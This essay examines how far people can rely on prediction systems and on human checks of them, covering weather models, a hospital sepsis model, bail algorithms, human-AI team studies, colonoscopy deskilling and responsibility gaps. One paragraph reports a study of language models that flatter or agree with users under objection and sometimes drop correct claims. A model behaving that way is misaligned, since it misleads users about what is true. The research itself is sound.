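A system with an excellent track record can still fail when conditions go beyond anything in that record. Researchers can measure this in weather forecasting, because a weather record is broken somewhere nearly every day. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) tested several AI weather models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything in the models' training data. Such models had matched or beaten the European weather centre's physical model on standard tests, but the physical model was more accurate on the record-breaking events at nearly every lead time.

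The AI models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for the hottest events and too warm for the coldest, and the errors grew the further an event went beyond the old record. A model can still have a good average score despite these errors, because records are a tiny share of all forecasts. The models in the study, which include GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, date from around 2023, and developers have since changed how they train such models. Newer ones may do better, but a good average score isn't enough to show that.

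Forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong in a similar way. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, but Cassi's system was level with it by July.

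Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for current circumstances. That works badly when the rate is changing quickly. But the failed forecasts about AI are not independent of one another. If progress between 2022 and 2026 was faster than anyone had good reason to expect, that would have made all the forecasts too low, and they should be counted as one large mistake rather than a dozen separate ones.

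### When outsiders checked a vendor's figures

The forecasting contests are public, and their organisers don't sell the systems. Buyers of prediction software often have only the seller's figures, as hospitals did with Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of these involved sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had been using the model without a published test of this kind.

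Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A 2024 study at Michigan, by Kamran and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, suggests one way a test can make such a model look better than it is. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from a patient's whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

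The model was thus picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which made it accurate but not much use as a warning. A forecasting agent that repeats the market price has the same weakness. A useful test of either system has to compare its predictions with what its users already know when they ask.

### Whether people are already near the limit

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are computer scientists who doubt that AI will soon surpass people at most work. They expect that it will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of what happens in the world is down to chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy. In chess, by contrast, human players left a lot of room for improvement.

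The results so far don't refute the idea that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they are, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. The current draw between AI systems and the professionals is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with AI being on course to overtake them. Profits on prediction markets don't settle the question either, because a bot can make money from careless bettors without being better than a trained team.

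Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves seems to count against this, because prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches hard to predict, for example by spreading talent evenly. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals' Brier scores are 0.13 better than they would get by always forecasting 50%, while the markets in the sports study were only 0.04 better. This shows that politics is more predictable than sport, but not how much of it remains for AI to predict.

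His better argument is that people once thought professional superforecasters were near the limit, and then a team called Samotsvety did better, by its own account. If AI beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat earlier forecasters, it would score 65 on the scale where professionals score 35, but that figure rests only on an analogy. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is mainly about teams, so evidence that a good team can beat individual superforecasters doesn't count against it.

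To refute them, an AI would have to beat teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical questions whose answers were not yet known, by a margin both sides had agreed in advance was meaningful. The teams would have to be free to discuss each question, revise their forecasts and use simple tools. If scores varied as much as they did at Metaculus in spring, 200 questions would be enough to measure the gap to within about 2.5 points and so identify a lead of 5 or more. In July 2026 Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

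The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a simple tool. Riviere already treats his company's AI as another professional whose forecasts help him improve his own. If the human team could consult the agent it was competing against, it could always draw by copying the agent's answers, and the prediction could hardly turn out wrong.

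## Whether a human check improves the prediction

Forecasters can match an AI system by copying its answers, but to beat it they have to know when to depart from them. Defenders of the total evidence view think people can often do this, while preemptionists expect most departures to make the forecast worse. The most direct test compares how well a task is done by people alone, by the system alone, and by people who can see the system's output.

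### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments of this kind from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the paper compares results using Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

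In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated successor in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, such as language models. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern was the same (95% intervals in brackets).

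| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54).

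The second row of the table is a demanding comparison because the researchers knew afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better, whereas an organisation often has to choose without knowing. The 2026 figure also uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results varied widely between experiments, and many of the tasks did not involve prediction. But in 2024 the loss was clear for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, which are closer to prediction than writing or drawing is.

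One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on these two.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. We can estimate how large the difference in judgement may have been by assuming that each question had two possible answers, that errors were independent, and that people kept any answer they shared with the AI. People would then have disagreed with the AI on about 48% of the reviews. To score 69% overall, they must have settled about 60% of those disagreements correctly, whereas always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of them correctly. They would have disagreed with the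 AI on about 36% of the birds and settled 86% of those disagreements correctly, whereas always trusting themselves would have settled 61% correctly.

On the same assumptions, either the person or the AI had the right answer for 88% of the reviews, so participants could have gained a lot by judging disagreements well, but they lacked a way of telling which answer was right.

### Averaging a strong forecast with a weaker one

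An organisation can also combine forecasts without asking anyone to choose between them. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tried this with 30 American technology ventures raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The forecasters all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words to predict which ventures would raise the most. The researchers registered the forecasts before the results were known.

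Each language model ranked the 30 ventures by comparing every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 ventures. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers as a group 0.19. When Csaszar and colleagues merged the best model's ranking with the best investor's, the combined ranking scored 0.67, lower than the model alone. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a better system makes the predictions worse.

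A weaker forecaster doesn't always drag down a stronger one, though. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ with each other, their average has a correlation of about

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*₁₂))

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.58, averaging the rankings of a model that scores 0.74 and an investor who scores 0.45 gives a combined score of 0.67, the figure in the study. At 0.2, the combined score would be 0.77, above the model's own score. An investor with the same record could therefore have improved the forecast if her mistakes had been less like the model's.

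Everyone in the study read the same summary, so people had little chance to be different in this way. Nobody saw the model's ranking before making their own, so the study tested averaging rather than human checking of the model's ranking. The researchers also picked the best model after the results were in. The order of the models changed considerably on a second set of 26 ventures (the two orders had a correlation of 0.54), so a company couldn't be sure of picking the best one in advance.

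The managers did much better at picking the top ventures. The five they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much. Someone who only wants to find the few big successes might therefore prefer the managers, even though their overall ranking was barely better than chance.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Bail judges see the system's output before they decide. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and, in effect, a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

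As in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, and the court assigned cases almost at random. This let them estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But about 10%, or roughly six judges, did better than the algorithm.

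Those judges were hard to distinguish from the rest. They had similar years of experience and political affiliations, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The skilled judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of information that the algorithm ignored, such as a pretrial officer's notes on a defendant's mental health. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained new algorithms to imitate the judges using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The skilled judges did better than their imitations, so the extra information helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise.

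The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings that predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the skilled judges did. The skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

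This evidence about causes is only suggestive. The skilled judges also ordered counselling or drug treatment more often, which may have prevented some misconduct, so their results may partly reflect prevention rather than better prediction. The study also does not show what a judge might learn from a proper hearing, because these judges usually decided from the report beforehand and their video hearings generally took less than five minutes.

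### Too little reliance and too much

People can go wrong by ignoring a good system or by trusting it when they should not. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the first mistake. Across five studies, 2,367 participants predicted either how well business students would do or how each American state ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

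The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's past forecasts with the true answers, and others saw a person's, both or neither.

Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Their confidence in the model fell after they saw its mistakes, but larger human mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in people. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

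Most participants were students or online workers, and they had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus round, so the experiments don't show how an expert handles individual cases. Participants were more willing to choose the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts instead of their own, though this compares separate experiments. Professionals whose work a system might replace may therefore be especially reluctant to use it.

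The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

The same person can rely on a prediction system both too much and too little, because people react to the errors they notice. A loan officer who sees a borrower default after the software rated him safe may distrust its approvals for months. She never learns which of its refusals were mistaken, so she goes on accepting them. She then relies too little on the approvals and too much on the refusals, and telling her either to trust the software more or to trust it less would reduce one mistake and worsen the other.

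### What makes people defer

Language models often display their reasoning before giving an answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages deference in two stages. The display makes the system seem to think, and so seem like something a person could delegate a judgement to. Users who believe that AI is more intelligent or objective than people then have a reason to do so. Yet the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

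Lack and colleagues base their argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment. They cite, among other findings, one that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. They conclude that developers should discourage models from giving users reasons at all. But users would then also lose the chance to catch a forecast that rests on a false claim.

In the 2024 analysis of pooled experiments, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002). This result doesn't show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes her follow it more often will improve her results, even a worthless explanation. Researchers would have to show that people with explanations beat the AI.

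Fear of blame can also change how closely people follow a system. Albright's study of bail recommendations, described earlier, points to this, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more closely without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

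A user of a forecasting agent might try to check it by objecting to its answer. Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 language models respond to objections in 2,310 scripted conversations. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies but apologised to, praised or agreed with the user in 85%. The rate at which they dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. A polite concession or a dropped claim is therefore poor evidence that the objection was sound, since some models give way under pressure alone. The study did not test forecasting agents, so users of one would need to test how it responds to objections.

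### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on a system every day may slowly lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The software detects growths rather than forecasting them, but the concern about losing skill is the same.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

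Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the periods in ways the researchers may not have fully corrected for. The study also doesn't report how long doctors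 spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. A Norwegian trial from June 2026 suggests that they may not. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

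| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it.

In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times what they had been before. For experienced doctors in Norway, the figure for polyps was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for those doctors, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies measured different things and both involved few doctors, so it is still unclear whether AI erodes this skill. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to doctors who train with AI from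 the start.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm as long as a person keeps some control over the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that legislators have assumed people can do this job without properly examining whether they can. If they can't, the policy makes the algorithm seem safe and so reduces scrutiny of it, while the problems that worried legislators remain.

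The bail study supports Green's doubt, since most judges with the power to correct the algorithm made its results worse. The doubt would remain even if every overseer were conscientious, because someone who studies a report carefully may still give weight to the wrong facts.

Human oversight may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because it can prevent serious harm. For example, an official who reviews 1,000 automated benefit decisions might introduce ten small errors but stop one false accusation of fraud that would have ruined a family. A government that wants this kind of protection should test whether reviewers catch such cases.

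Defenders of oversight can also reply that people have failed at it because their working conditions made success unlikely. On this view, oversight can work if the overseer has separate information, enough time and feedback on her decisions. The evidence is strongest for separate information, because the skilled judges did better by using facts that the algorithm lacked. The case for time is mostly common sense. A judge who decides from a report before a hearing of a few minutes can't find out much that the report leaves out, but the bail study doesn't compare hurried judges with unhurried ones.

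The experiments on predicting reoffending suggest that feedback helps, but feedback after every practice forecast led many of Dietvorst's participants to abandon the more accurate algorithm. An overseer needs to see how her overrides compare with the system's original answers over many cases, because the latest outcome is too easy to misread.

Hurricane specialists have three advantages: they have live aircraft data, they get about three hours to prepare a forecast, and they see the outcome within days. In 2025 they beat DeepMind's model on wind speed in the eastern Pacific, though not on most track forecasts.

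### When overriding has helped

Overriding the system has helped where people were already better than it at the task, as with the bird pictures. Being better gets harder as systems improve, and an expert who outperformed the system two years ago may not do so now. A hospital or bank therefore has to keep comparing its staff with the current version of its software.

A human check has also helped where a person had relevant information that the system lacked and gave it the right weight. The skilled judges are the best evidence for this, and the broken leg is the textbook case. The other judges received the same kind of report but most of them used it badly, so having the information was not enough. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the additional facts matter, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test whether such training works.

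Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person review a finished answer. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI did different parts of a task did better relative to the stronger of the two (p = 0.031). That result is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In forecasting, a person could ring the factory to ask whether it has stopped ordering materials, and the agent could then work out how the answer changes the probability.

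Limiting the size of adjustments could reduce the damage from bad overrides. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A bank might let officers move a default risk by up to two percentage points on their own judgement and require documented evidence for anything more. The limit would suit everyday doubts, but an officer with a broken-leg fact needs to be able to make a large change.

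An organisation could instead reserve overrides for the people who are good at them, but it may struggle to identify them. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each over nearly three and a half years, or about 110 overrides each at the overall override rate. Suppose each override is either right or wrong. With 110 overrides, the 95% margin of error on a judge's success rate is about 9 percentage points, so a judge who is right 55% of the time is hard to distinguish from one who is right half the time. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 overrides, or about 12 years at that pace. In practice it would take longer, because when a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, nobody finds out whether she was right.

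## Who is responsible when a prediction is wrong

Someone who uses a prediction can cause harm by following it or by overriding it, and those harmed will want to know who is to blame. The moral answer can differ from the legal one, since a person may deserve blame for something that no law forbids.

### Bad predictions and unlucky ones

Suppose software estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending at 10%, a judge releases him, and he commits a crime. The crime doesn't show that the prediction was bad, just as a dry day doesn't show that a forecast of rain was bad.

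When someone the software rated at a 10% risk of reoffending commits another crime, that is weak evidence against the software. Suppose there was already a 5% chance that the software had a serious fault, meaning that 30% of the people it rates at 10% reoffend. The crime is three times as likely if the fault exists, so the probability of a fault rises from 5% to about 14% (from odds of 1:19 to 3:19). That is a reason to check the software, but not yet to blame anyone for it.

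A run of cases can show much more than a single case. If a court released 100 unrelated defendants, each rated at a 10% risk of reoffending, and 20 of them reoffended, the ratings were almost certainly too low. If the ratings were accurate, 20 or more would reoffend only about 0.2% of the time.

Blame for a single prediction has to depend on how people made it. If the software used another man's criminal record, the prediction was bad even if the defendant never breaks the law again. A sound prediction can also lead to a bad decision, for example if someone accepts a 10% risk of murder, which is far too high.

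### One case and four parties

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a fictional judge who must either jail a repeat drunk driver or give him probation. She gives him probation, and he drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, an algorithm had recommended probation.

Suppose the algorithm put the man's risk at 10%, but the true figure for drivers with his history was 30%. The training data left out convictions from other states, and he had two.

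| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The data left out other states' convictions | Add the missing records, or make the software flag the omission |
| Vendor | The developers had warned it, and it put the warning deep in the manual | Show the warning beside every score |
| Court administration | Many local defendants came from a neighbouring state | Test the software on the court's own past cases |
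| Judge | The file listed both convictions, and the screen said "low risk" | Ask whether the score counted them |

Each party can blame another. The developers disclosed the fault, the vendor printed the warning, the court trusted the vendor, and the judge trusted the court. But one party's blame doesn't reduce another's, so the judge's carelessness doesn't excuse the vendor. The vendor's conduct looks worst, because it knew about the fault and could easily have made the warning prominent.

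Who is responsible depends on the facts. If the file had not listed the convictions, the judge would have had little reason to doubt the score. If the 10% had been accurate, nobody would have made a bad prediction, and the only question left would be whether to release someone with that risk.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In this case, somebody knew about the fault. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns harms that nobody could have foreseen. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made this argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about autonomous weapons. Together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

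1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she could foresee it and had enough control over what caused it.
2. When a system learns its own rules, its makers and users can't foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So it isn't fair to blame them for the harm it does in that case.
4. It makes no sense to blame the system, which can't suffer and so can't be punished.
5. Therefore there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

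Matthias explains that the manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave. The operator accepts responsibility by using the machine, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't behave as described. But no manual can describe exactly what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold.

One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss cancers very rarely, but took less care to prevent false alarms. If it wrongly tells a healthy patient that he has cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, as long as everyone knew the system's limits.

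This example raises a problem for the second premise, because the makers knew that some patients would get false alarms, even though they couldn't foresee which ones. Matthias replies that a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't guarantee that the machine won't make a mistake, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. Yet people often blame someone for taking a known risk even if he couldn't have known whom it would harm, as when a drunk driver hits a pedestrian.

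Users of a properly tested prediction system can foresee roughly how often it will be wrong. They deserve blame if that risk was unreasonable. If it was reasonable, as it may have been with the cancer software, nobody did anything wrong and so nobody deserves blame, even though the machine learned its own rules.

Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that if the weapon were merely unpredictable, the commander who used it would be responsible for its mistakes, just as commanders are responsible for long-range artillery shells that land off target. But he thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander if the weapon really chose its own targets, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

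Most prediction systems are more like artillery than like Sparrow's weapon. A bank that automatically refuses loans above a 10% risk has chosen the cut-off and accepted that some refusals will be mistaken. Sparrow also mentions a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Whether she deserves blame for shooting down the wrong aircraft depends on what she had reason to believe about the computer. Whoever approved it for combat is responsible for much of what she believed.

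### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** there is nobody whom it is fair to blame, as when a self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on opaque software may be unable to give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
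- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies, because programmers and private contractors now make choices that officials used to make.
- **Active responsibility:** people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't or won't fulfil it. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that protecting her customers' privacy is not her job.

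One kind of responsibility gap can exist without another. The vendor in the drunk-driving case is clearly at fault, so there is no culpability gap, but the pedestrian's family may still be unable to get an explanation from a private company.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that these problems are older than learning machines. Bureaucracies have long divided decisions among so many people that nobody is clearly at fault, which scholars call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, and some of their contributions are harder to understand.

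### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides responses to responsibility gaps into three groups: some people doubt that the gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and others think they are a serious problem.

Some critics reply that people have more control than the argument assumes. A commander who can choose not to launch a weapon can prevent it from killing anyone, even if she can't control what it does after launch. Similarly, a court can choose whether to use risk scores. This reply works only where people have a real choice, so it applies better to the court than to a judge whose court requires her to use the scores.

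People choose an algorithm's training data, its goal and its role in the decision, as Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* in reply to developers who attribute an algorithm's behaviour to the data rather than to themselves. Both the makers and their clients have to answer for those choices, even if nobody wrote the rules that the algorithm learned.

The user has duties too. Babushkina argues that a responsible decision-maker has to assess her reasons for believing a system's output before she acts on it. In her example, you will adopt an animal you can't see if it is a dog, and software classifies it as very probably a dog. The software has a high success rate, but it identifies wolves by the snow in the background of their photos. Most people wouldn't think of snow, but they could ask what kinds of photos the developers had tested the software on. Users should investigate more when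 a mistake could do more harm, so a family should ask a lot of questions before taking home an animal that might be a wolf.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility to deal with easily, rather than too little. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver still has to answer to the family, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He may only need to explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. Many of the people who design, test and use an AI system could owe a similar answer.

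This is a good account of what people owe after an unlucky prediction. A judge who reasonably released a man with a 10% risk doesn't deserve blame for his crime, but she shouldn't dismiss it as a statistic when his victim asks why she released him. The account doesn't fill the culpability gap, because Kiener's driver is not to blame. It also applies only to people who caused the harm, and it may be hard to show that the developers did if the judge would have released the man without seeing a score.

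In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. This may be true in the long run, but people harmed by a new system need to know who is responsible before their society has worked that out.

Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but don't think they are always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that they are sometimes welcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related view from Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but people still disagree about what they are for AI. Until they agree, neither a developer nor a victim can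 show whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

*Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a reply to the philosopher Peter Königs, argues that it makes no sense to call something a responsibility gap and then be indifferent to it. This is mostly a point about the word "gap". If nobody is to blame because everyone took proper care, people can regret the harm without thinking that anything is missing.

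### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure when she had little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

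The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Two pilots also moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

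French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had started replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

The pilots did make serious mistakes, and for some time they could have saved the plane. Elish argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified. She contrasts this with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, where the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not see that the machine was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone when an accident is sudden and well publicised and the operator could see that something was wrong.

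A human check on a prediction system can create the same problem. If a hospital gives a nurse 30 seconds to approve each of the software's predictions, she will probably catch few errors, and she will be on record as having approved the rest.

### Whom the public blames

Ozer and colleagues studied how people assign blame by showing their drunk-driving case to representative samples of Americans. The first study had 2,765 participants in two samples. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and she either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to jail the driver. In every version the driver got probation and killed a pedestrian. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

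The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to blame the judge less if she had followed the algorithm than if she had decided alone, and more if she had rejected its advice.

Participants blamed the judge more when she followed the algorithm's advice than when she decided alone, by 9% of the scale's length, or about 0.8 points. When she rejected the advice, blame rose by about 6%, or roughly half a point. These effects were small, and the source of the advice made no significant difference. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

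The second study, with 1,423 participants, compared only three cases, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or rejected its advice. The effects of following and rejecting the advice pointed the same way as in the first study, but neither was statistically significant. When the judge rejected the advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than people with the least. When she followed it, some participants thought she had given up her duty to use her own judgement, and they blamed her more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm, but that effect was itself too small to distinguish from zero.

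The results count against the fear that officials can escape public blame by pointing to an algorithm, but officials may not know this. The bail judges in Albright's study apparently expected a lenient recommendation to protect them from blame. They may have been wrong about the public, or worried more about reporters and political opponents than about the average citizen.

The experiments also covered only one kind of mistake. They didn't test how people would judge someone who jailed a harmless man on an algorithm's advice.

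### The user's dilemma

A person who has seen a prediction can be blamed for not thinking for herself if she follows it and it is wrong, or for ignoring a precise figure on the record if she overrides it and it is right.

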